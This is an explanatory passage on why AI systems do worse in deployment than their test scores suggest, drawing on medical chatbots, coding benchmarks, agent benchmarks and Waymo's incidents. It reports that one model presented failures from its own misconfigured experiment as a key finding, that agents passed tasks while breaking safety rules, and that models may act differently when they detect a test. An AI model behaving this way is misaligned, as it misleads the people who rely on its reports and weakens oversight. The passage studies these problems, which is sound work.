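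Some models also change during use through test-time adaptation, adjusting themselves to incoming inputs without seeing their labels. This can help with a shift in the data, but the model can also collapse and give every input the same label. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm for such models that needs no labels for the new inputs. Suppose 3% of answers on labelled test data were uncertain but right, and 12% of answers in use are uncertain. Ignoring sampling error, the alarm's lower bound on the current error rate is 12% − 3%, or 9%.

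The bound holds only if the share of answers that are uncertain but right has grown no more than the share that are confident but wrong. A harmless change that made the model less confident could break this condition and cause a false alarm. The condition mostly held in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, and the alarm detected a collapsed model soon after its error rose. But checking the condition requires labelled cases from actual use. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiment, this kind of monitor never raised an alarm.

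### Conformal prediction

Monitoring can also adjust how cautious a model's answers are. Conformal prediction turns a single answer into a set of plausible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a model that predicts waiting times at a clinic, it works as follows:

1. Collect 999 past cases that the model did not train on, and record how many minutes each prediction was off by.
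2. Find the 900th smallest of these errors, say 12 minutes.
3. For a new patient, give the prediction plus or minus 12 minutes.

If the new case and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, the ranking argument for the twentieth site also applies here, so the new error has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest of the 1,000. This holds however poor the model is, but a poor model gives wide intervals.

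When waiting times drift, the old errors no longer represent the new ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this with a simple rule. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate (here 10%), $\alpha_t$ the rate used to set the interval for case $t$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ equal to 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. Then

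$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

With Gibbs and Candès's step size, $\gamma = 0.005$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005 and narrows the next interval.

The average miss rate approaches 10% for any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent has chosen. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the interval includes every possible value and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. So $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. The total of all the updates is therefore limited, and dividing it by $\gamma T$ gives

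$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is 10%, the miss rate is within 18 points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 1.8 points after 10,000.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of cases. Suppose 1,800 easy cases in a row are hits, so that $\alpha_t$ rises from 0.1 to 1 and the intervals shrink to almost nothing. If the clinic then changes its booking system, the next 220 or so intervals could all miss before $\alpha_t$ falls to 0, but the miss rate over the whole period would be only 11%. A larger step size would shorten the run of misses but make the intervals less stable.

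The rule can work well in practice. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much the prices of 12 stocks would fluctuate. The intervals' coverage over two-year periods stayed close to 90%, while intervals without the adjustment did badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Stock prices suit the method because the true outcome is known the next day.

### Late, missing and altered labels

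Medical outcomes are often slow to arrive. If a diagnosis takes 90 days to confirm and a model handles 1,000 cases a day, the model will process 90,000 cases after a change before the first of them is labeled. A sequential test still controls false alarms when labels are late, but it can't detect the change until labels for those cases arrive.

Some cases never get a label. Doctors rarely take a tissue sample from a patient whose scan the model called healthy, so a tumour it missed may go unnoticed. If 30% of cases have no label and the model is wrong on 2% of the rest, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't narrow this range, but following up a random sample of the unlabelled patients would.

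Treatment can also change the outcome that serves as the label. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If early antibiotics prevent half of those cases, only 20 flagged patients develop sepsis, and the other 20 correct warnings look like false alarms. The model appears less accurate the faster staff respond. A hospital could measure the model's accuracy by withholding a random share of the alarms, but this would deny some patients useful treatment. Specialists could instead review the records as they stood at the time of the alarm, though they would have to judge what would have happened without treatment.

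### Monitoring rules

There is little settled guidance on how to monitor AI systems in general. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; NIST, 2026) draws on three workshops and a literature review. It groups gaps, barriers and open questions by category of monitoring, and reports repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. NIST described the field as fragmented when it announced the report.

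Medical devices, including diagnostic software, have older and more specific rules. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. They must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. In the United States, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can also order further surveillance of some higher-risk devices.

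Neither set of rules specifies how many cases every manufacturer must label or how large a rise in error must trigger an alarm. Incident reports can't make up for this, because they include only the failures that someone noticed and linked to the device. If a model's error rose from 2% to 4% and doctors blamed the extra missed tumours on difficult scans, the number of reports might not change.

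## Differences between the tested task and the actual use

Tests often score a substitute for what users need, so a hospital could test a model on a random sample of its own recent cases and still misjudge how useful it will be. For example, a medical exam tests whether a model can name a disease from a full description, but someone at home with chest pain needs to know whether to call an ambulance. This difference is the last term, $D - R_t$, in the sum from the first section, and it would remain even if P and Q were identical.

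### People using medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with 1,298 members of the public and ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to get help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, from any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

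| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. Raman and colleagues broke down the results of the same trial and attributed about half of the total rise in error to the step from simulated conversation to real users.

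Even when tested without users, the models were much worse at choosing what to do than at naming the condition. A test of diagnosis would therefore have made their advice look better than it was.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. As a hypothetical example, suppose users mention the important symptoms 70% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users include that condition in their final answer 60% of the time. If all three steps are necessary, the overall success rate is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 40%. Perfect medical knowledge would raise this only to 42%, while asking better questions, so that 90% of users mentioned the important symptoms, would raise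 it to 51%.

Bean and colleagues found that simulating patients with a second language model, which could save developers money, did not predict the failures they saw with real people. Their study also differs from actual use because the participants were not ill. People who feel a pain themselves may describe it better than people who have read about it, or worse if they are frightened.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

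Code is a popular subject for benchmarks because programmers can check it automatically. One such benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems mentioned in the discussion of contamination. It uses two sets of tests to check a model's change to the code, according to the research group Epoch AI. One set should fail before the change and pass after it, and the other should pass both times. The change counts as a solution if both sets pass after it.

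The people who maintain a project must instead decide whether to add the change to their software. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review code that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for this benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions, since a reviewer may also reject good code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers reviewed 296 contributions, and many of the rejections were for failing to fix the underlying problem rather than for poor style.

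Code can pass a test without solving the problem because tests check only some inputs. Suppose a booking program crashes on leap days, and the test uses 29 February 2024. A change that treats that one date as a special case would pass, but the program would crash again on 29 February 2028.

An earlier, smaller METR comparison from August 2025 had a similar result. An agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on about 38% of 18 real tasks, but none of it was ready to use as written.

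Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that programmers write such tests to check one specific change, so a different change that works just as well can fail them. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, but the flawed tasks OpenAI found in its audit make up at least 16% of the benchmark.

Let $s$ be the share of tasks on which a model's code passes, $a$ the share of passing code that maintainers would accept, and $b$ the share of failing code that they would accept. The share of tasks with acceptable code is

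$$sa + (1-s)b.$$

If $s = 60\%$ of solutions pass the tests, and $a = 50\%$ of the passing solutions and $b = 10\%$ of the failing ones are good, then 34% of all solutions are good, and the benchmark score is 26 percentage points too high. The score would be too low only if the tests rejected more good solutions than they accepted bad ones. METR's review measures $a$, but not $b$.

### Whole pieces of work

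Some work has no automatic test. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They add that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if a person had submitted it.

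The 65% may overstate how much of the work was done, because the requirements that a model misses may be the hardest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone relying on that report would have drawn a false conclusion, even if the report met every other requirement.

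In November 2026 Epoch AI tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores. The tasks were few and came from one employer, so the results can't show how the models would do in other offices. They do show that a model can have the highest available benchmark scores and still fail to meet a demanding user's standard.

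### Long tasks

Many benchmark questions take one step, while a job may take dozens. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 20 steps is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%.$$

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 98% of single steps right has a 13% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To complete 20 steps without an error 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.5% of single steps right, making about a quarter as many errors per step.

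If errors cluster in certain tasks, assuming they are independent underestimates how many tasks the agent completes. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on 90% of tasks and gets 80% of steps right on the rest. Its average per step is still 98%, but it completes about 90% of 20-step tasks, because all of its mistakes fall in the other 10%.

Correction also helps. If the agent or its user catches and repairs a share $c$ of the mistakes before they do any harm, the chance of completing $n$ steps becomes

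$$\left(1 - 0.02(1-c)\right)^n.$$

| Errors, averaging 2% per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, none corrected | 67% | 13% |
| Independent, 80% corrected | 92% | 67% |
| All in a tenth of tasks, none corrected | 90% | 90% |

Agents with the same single-step score can therefore have success rates on long tasks from 13% to 90%. Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes, as when an agent misreads a price and uses the wrong figure in every later calculation. These further mistakes make no difference when the first one already ruins the result, but they make repairs harder, so $c$ may be lower late in a task than early on.

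Testing whole tasks avoids these assumptions. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, each in a workspace with messy files and conflicting data sources. The tasks come from patterns in real, anonymised AI conversations (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. If every task had 20 independent steps, that would correspond to 97.7% success per step. The top three models were within 1.1 points of each other, a gap too small to reliably predict which would do best on new tasks.

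In ShellBench, an agent's attempt passed only if it was both correct and safe. Of the 53,100 attempts, 26,151 met the correctness requirements, but 2,589 of these broke a safety rule, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026). Checking only the final result would have raised the overall pass rate from 44% to 49%. The choice of harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools, made less difference, with average pass rates ranging from 42.9% to 45.2% across the five harnesses.

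All these attempts took place in simulated workspaces, and a model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in actual use.

### Consistency

A model that is right 98% of the time could fail every time on 2% of tasks, or occasionally on all of them. The average score is the same in both cases, but the first is easier to manage because users can learn which tasks to avoid.

In early 2026, Princeton researchers including Kapoor and Narayanan measured the reliability of 14 models on two agent benchmarks. They tested whether a model gives the same result when it repeats a task, performs consistently when the task changes slightly, fails predictably and avoids severe mistakes. Newer models were much more capable than older ones but only slightly more reliable.

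*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November, tests whether models are consistent on very easy questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts are grouped in families of four, each with one original question and three close variants. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model answered all four prompts correctly on all four attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result on this stricter measure, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

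These models had the necessary ability, since they scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. Most of their errors must have fallen in a minority of the families, because the models answered all 16 questions correctly in 85.8% of families, whereas independent errors at 97% accuracy per answer would have left only 61%. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did with text. A company that processes only text could expect fewer failures of this kind.

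Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one model from an earlier panel had got it wrong, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. Models should make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions, so the scores are not everyday error rates.

### When use goes better than the test

People can also raise performance in use above the test score. The agents in METR's study got one attempt and no comments from reviewers, while a human programmer whose code is rejected can revise it. METR therefore does not interpret the rejections as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. The agents could probably have made some of the rejected code acceptable on a second attempt if a reviewer had commented on it, but this would have taken the reviewer's time.

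Users also choose which tasks to give a model. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of two kinds of task, and a model succeeds on 90% of one kind and 30% of the other. The model's test error is 40%. If users learn to give it only the first kind, its deployment error is 10% and the deployment gap is −30 points. Something similar happened at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, although the model did badly when asked to design a more complicated graphic.

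Both advantages depend on users being able to tell good output from bad. A maintainer can read a code change and see what is wrong with it. But the participants in Bean and colleagues' study wanted medical advice because they lacked the knowledge to judge it, so they had little chance of correcting the models' mistakes.

### Field trials

A field trial measures all of this directly. Researchers randomly choose which users or tasks get the system, let people work as usual, and compare the outcomes that matter to the users. Random assignment means the two groups differ only by chance before the trial, so a large difference afterwards can be attributed to the system. Because the cases, users and standard of success are real, the result needs no correction for distribution shift at the time and place of the trial.

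METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects that they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. Asking users whether a system helps is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

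Trials need many people when the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 45% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.45 \times 0.55 + 0.50 \times 0.50)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

people in each group. Recruiting them and waiting for the outcomes can take months, and the result applies to the version they used. Bean and colleagues published their study in February 2026, but GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024. Epoch AI's much smaller evaluation covered Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October, and by November it had to test their successors.

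A new model can differ from an older one in more than its success rate. It may ask patients about symptoms they forgot to mention, or write code whose faults are harder for a reviewer to see. Multiplying its benchmark score by the share of an older model's passing code that maintainers accepted assumes that they would accept the same share of the new model's. People also change their behavior. When METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, some programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the remaining tasks no longer represented their work.

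Companies can keep the evidence more current by giving each new version to a random share of users first and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's. This compares the new version only with the old one. Companies would have to withhold the AI from some users to find out whether either version is better than no AI.

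## Separating limits of knowledge from engineering failures

A field trial can show that a system fails more often than its test results suggested, but not how to fix it. Better engineering can remove some parts of this gap, but others depend on facts that can't be learned from the available data or that nobody can know yet.

### Finding what would shrink the gap

Developers can sort the parts of a gap by asking five questions in order:

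1. Would a clean test protocol shrink it? Developers score the unchanged model on a fresh test set that they collected in the same way but never used. If the error rises by more than chance explains, and the new cases are no harder, then reuse or leakage made the old score too low.
2. Would more random samples shrink it? If the interval around the test score is wide, part of the gap may be luck.
3. Would labels from the place of use shrink it? A random sample of real cases, scored by what users need, measures the effects of distribution shift and of differences in the task. Developers can also use the labels to retrain the model.
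4. Would a narrower operational domain shrink it? The operational domain is the set of conditions in which developers intend people to use a system. If failures cluster in conditions that operators can recognise, the operators can stop using the system there.
5. Does the rest depend on cases that nobody has observed? Only an assumption can put a number on this part. It is an epistemic limit, meaning that the obtainable data can't settle it without an untested assumption.

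Suppose a car park's image classifier has an error of 2% on its old test set and 2.5% on a fresh one, each with 10,000 images. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large, so about half a point probably comes from reusing the old test set. In the car park, where half the images are taken at night, the error is 6.5%, with 1.5% on day images and 11.5% on night images. Developers could use labelled night images to retrain the model. Until then, the owner can pay someone to check the night images and leave the day images to the model, with an error of 1.5%. None of these steps shows how often the model will be wrong when snow first covers the cars.

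The order matters because developers who skip a question can mistake a fixable fault for bad luck. A hospital might blame unusual patients for a fall in accuracy when the cause was data leakage.

### Impossible, unaffordable or too early

Some questions cannot be answered with the kind of data available, however much of it there is. The unlabelled blood results in the earlier example fit label shift and covariate shift equally well. If one of the two assumptions is true, labelling about 65 randomly chosen results would usually be enough to tell whether 80% or 67% of the people have the disease. Other questions cannot be answered with any data that could be collected, such as whether a particular patient who received antibiotics would have developed sepsis without them.

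Other questions have answers, but finding them would take too much testing. An example is whether an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours. The amount of testing that is practical changes over time, as the growth of driverless fleets since 2016 shows.

Some data don't exist yet, such as scans from a machine that a hospital will install in June. The hospital can set a date after which nobody may rely on the old test, and plan a new test for June.

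### The assurance gap

Engineers have to decide whether a system is safe enough while some of these questions remain open. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe this decision as checking a safety contract. Let $A(i)$ mean that input $i$ meets the stated assumptions, such as daylight and a working camera. Let $G(i, M(i))$ mean that the output of model $M$ is acceptable, for example that it locates a dangerous object to within 20 centimetres. The ideal contract is

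$$A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i)) \quad \text{for every input } i.$$

Real models make mistakes, so the practical version sets a minimum success rate $c$, such as 99.99%:

$$\Pr\nolimits_Q\left(G \mid A\right) \ge c.$$

The actual failure rate is 1 minus this probability, and it weights each input by how often it occurs in use. The estimated failure rate is the share of failures among the tested inputs that meet the assumptions, with each input weighted equally. Burton and Herd use the term "assurance gap" for what people don't know about the difference between the two rates.

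The assurance gap differs from the deployment gap. A hospital that has measured a test error of 2% and a deployment error of 5% has a deployment gap of 3 percentage points but little assurance gap. A hospital that has never measured its deployment error can have a large assurance gap even if its deployment gap is zero.

Burton and Herd use four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow to describe what evidence can do about this. The examples in the table are for a classifier with a test error of 2%.

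| Level | Example | What evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance in the world | Will the classifier misread the next image, if its true error is exactly 2%? | Measure the variation, but not remove it |
| 2. Strength of the evidence | Is the error on P 2% or 3%? | Narrow the interval, with more random samples |
| 3. Completeness of the evidence | Do the test images represent the car park? | Check the match, with cases from the car park |
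| 4. Knowledge of the structure | Has anyone thought of every condition that matters? | Reveal an omission after something new happens, but not give a probability that none remain |

More test images from the wrong camera would reduce only the level 2 uncertainty. Burton and Herd note that numbers become less useful at each higher level, until only qualitative judgement remains.

Changing the task can sometimes remove a question at level 4. Developers of a system that detects pedestrians may not know every way a pedestrian can look. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not. A person in a carnival costume would then not have to resemble the pedestrians in the training data to be detected.

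### Defining a domain and leaving it safely

Engineers can often make an open-ended problem testable by defining an operational domain, building a detector that signals when the system has left it, and providing a fallback, such as stopping or handing over to a person.

Let $u$ be the share of trips that leave the domain, $m$ the share of those that the detector misses, and $e$ the failure rate inside the domain. Let $a$ be the share of all trips that use the fallback and $f$ the failure rate of the fallback. Even if the system fails on every departure that the detector misses, its overall failure rate is at most

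$$e + um + af.$$

Suppose one trip in 1,000 leaves the domain, and the detector catches 95% of these but raises a false alarm on 1% of other trips. The system then falls back on about 1.1% of trips. If it fails on 0.01% of trips inside the domain and 0.1% of those that use the fallback, and we assume it fails on every trip the detector misses, the overall failure rate is at most 0.01% + 0.005% + 0.001%, or about 0.016%. Without a detector, the limit would be 0.11%.

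This limit is reliable only if the values of $m$ and $f are trustworthy and the detector generalises. If the detector catches only half of the departures in a new city, the limit rises to about 0.06%. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driving system meant for freeways in daytime and good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but a camera has to check for fog, and if a learned model interprets the images, it will sometimes be wrong.

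The report also points out that many systems work in open worlds, where new things appear even inside the domain, such as a new type of vehicle on a familiar freeway on a clear day. Each learned component therefore needs a novelty detector, which compares the component's internal description of an object with its descriptions of known ones. But a neural network learns only the features that its training task requires. If it can tell apples from bananas by shape alone, its description of a blue ball may match that of an apple, in which case the detector will not flag the ball as new.

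Developers can estimate a novelty detector's error by leaving some known kinds of object out of training and checking whether the detector flags them. The estimate predicts performance after deployment only if those kinds are representative of the new ones the system will meet. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. They recommend an "outer loop", in which developers collect data on each novelty and retrain the system. Retraining helps with later encounters but not the first, when the system needs a cautious response, such as slowing down if it can't identify an object 100 metres ahead.

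Both the detector and the fallback have failed in Waymo's cars. On May 18, 2026, seven of them drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists two possible causes, that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or that it failed to recognise the construction zone. Only the second is a failure of detection. The fallback failed in a separate incident that April, when an empty car detected a flooded road that it might not be able to cross but slowed down instead of stopping, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

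After the May incidents, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational domain by restricting freeway driving. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways after further encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Road works are common and easy to stage on a test track, so unforeseeable conditions are a weak explanation for these failures.

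### Separate estimates for each situation

An average over the whole domain can hide conditions in which a system does badly. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps them apart:

1. Divide the operational domain into situations by combining conditions, such as weather and time of day.
2. In each situation, count the successes $r$ and failures $s$, and estimate the success rate as $(r+1)/(r+s+2)$. The added cases represent a starting guess of 50%, which matters only when there are few data.
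3. Estimate how often each situation occurs in use.
4. Average the success rates, weighting each by the frequency of its situation.

Sensors may not identify the situation with certainty. If there is an 80% chance that it was raining when a failure occurred, the method adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues tried this on a network that detects people and other objects in photographs taken from cars.

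| Situation | People detected | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25% |

With only 22 people in the last row, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Suppose a harbour town wants to use the detector, and 10% of its pedestrians appear in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight. The expected success rate is $0.9 \times 65\% + 0.1 \times 25\%$, or 61%. Uncertainty about performance in fog widens this to a range of 59.5% to 63%. If only the share of pedestrians in fog is uncertain, and it could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the range is 57% to 63%. With both uncertainties, it is 54% to 64%. Uncertainty about the share widens the range more, so to predict the average, the town should start by counting pedestrians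 in fog, which is also cheaper than testing the detector on more of them.

For safety, the low rate in fog matters more than the average. Herd and colleagues say it would justify either more testing or not using the system in those conditions. Even the top of the range, 44%, is far below the rate in clear daylight, so there is already good reason not to use the system in fog. But the range may be too narrow, because the 22 people could come from only a few photographs.

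The method gives about 21 times as much uncertainty about the overall rate as a single pooled count does. Much of this probably comes from the two cases added to each situation, because dividing the same data among 20 situations adds 40 cases instead of two. The figure doesn't mean that the margin of error is 21 times as wide.

Finer divisions leave less data for each situation. Ten conditions with three possible values each would create 59,049 situations, most with no test cases. Herd and colleagues also warn that the average covers only situations on the list. A condition that nobody thought of has a weight of zero, so the method does not reduce level 4 uncertainty.

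### Can anyone show that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Burton and Herd think developers can make a convincing safety argument for some systems. Promising cases include an opaque neural network with a simple, well-defined task and a well-understood system that works in a complicated environment. In both, developers would combine measurements with qualitative reasoning, begin under restrictive conditions, and relax them as evidence from use accumulates. If the environment, the task and the system are all poorly understood, they consider a convincing argument "not conceivable" with current methods.

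Herd and colleagues point out that most safety arguments, not only those for machine learning, use limited evidence to infer conclusions that nobody can prove. They say that industry neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for a whole system, and that engineers measure some components and reason about the others.

The opposing view is that such safety arguments rest on judgements that nobody can verify in time. The National Academies' conclusion about novelty detectors supports this, because a safety argument that relies on a detector also depends on the detector's untestable assumption. Attaching a level of confidence to each judgement doesn't solve the problem. Burton and Herd concede that these levels are also subjective, and that one can keep asking how certain each statement of uncertainty is.

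Some judgements can be partly tested. The National Academies recommend that several teams write requirements independently and treat close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. Comparing independent lists of hazards can also give a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another lists 50, with 32 in common. The second team found 80% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 80% of all hazards, there are about 62 in total. The two lists together contain 58, so about four are missing. But teams with similar training may overlook the same hazards, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and the estimate would then be too low.

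Research might replace more of the judgement with measurement. The National Academies list ten research gaps, including how to specify what training data must contain, verify large networks, and evaluate whole systems in use. They found that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use, and that researchers had largely neglected how systems recover from unexpected conditions. They also leave open whether analysing the task could bound the size of the distribution shift a system will meet. Without such a limit, the worst-case bounds described earlier still depend on an expert's choice.

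Relying on judgement is easiest to justify when a company expands slowly, because early mistakes harm fewer people and provide data for correcting them. But some failures can occur only in a larger fleet.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

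*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the data are counts of stops, and one car can stop several times. In at least 63 cases, about 4% of the stops, someone had to retrieve the car. SFCTA also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call took 53 minutes to reach a person. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the state regulator that the city's own records are incomplete, so the full effect on emergency services is unknown.

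Cars that each behave sensibly can together jam a city. Suppose every moving car meets a dark traffic signal once in ten minutes and sends a request for help at one in ten of them. Three workers take two minutes per request, so they can answer 1.5 a minute. With 100 cars, about one request arrives each minute and the workers keep up. With 200 cars, the queue grows until about 50 cars are stuck, when the 150 still moving send 1.5 requests a minute, matching the workers' capacity. Each stuck car waits about 33 minutes. In the formula $e + um + af$, the fallback's failure rate $f$ has risen because so many cars are using it at once.

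Neither tests of single cars nor small outages would reveal this problem. Waymo says that its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The cars also coped in the early stages of this outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

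The sorting procedure separates the parts of the failure as follows.

| Part of the failure | What would have reduced it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| More requests than staff could answer | A calculation or rehearsal for a city-wide outage, and more staff | Engineering |
| Stopped cars blocking roads | Tests of the whole fleet, and a rule to suspend service earlier | Engineering, including a narrower domain |
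| Not knowing the date and extent of the outage | Nothing available in advance | Too early to know |
| Not knowing what will next stop many cars at once | Only an assumption | Epistemic limit |

Most of the harm belongs in the first two rows. Waymo already had a rule for dark signals and experience of smaller outages, so a large outage was foreseeable, though its date was not. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar view. Fortune (2025) reported that he saw no apparent software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". Outsiders can't repeat the queue calculation with real numbers, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

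Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark intersections without asking for help. This addresses the cause of the December backlog, but not other events that stop many cars. On July 4, 2026, traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo's cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody can list every such event in advance, but Waymo could still limit the harm, for example by keeping enough staff and tow trucks to handle a set number of stopped cars, and by taking cars off the road when requests for help exceed a set rate.
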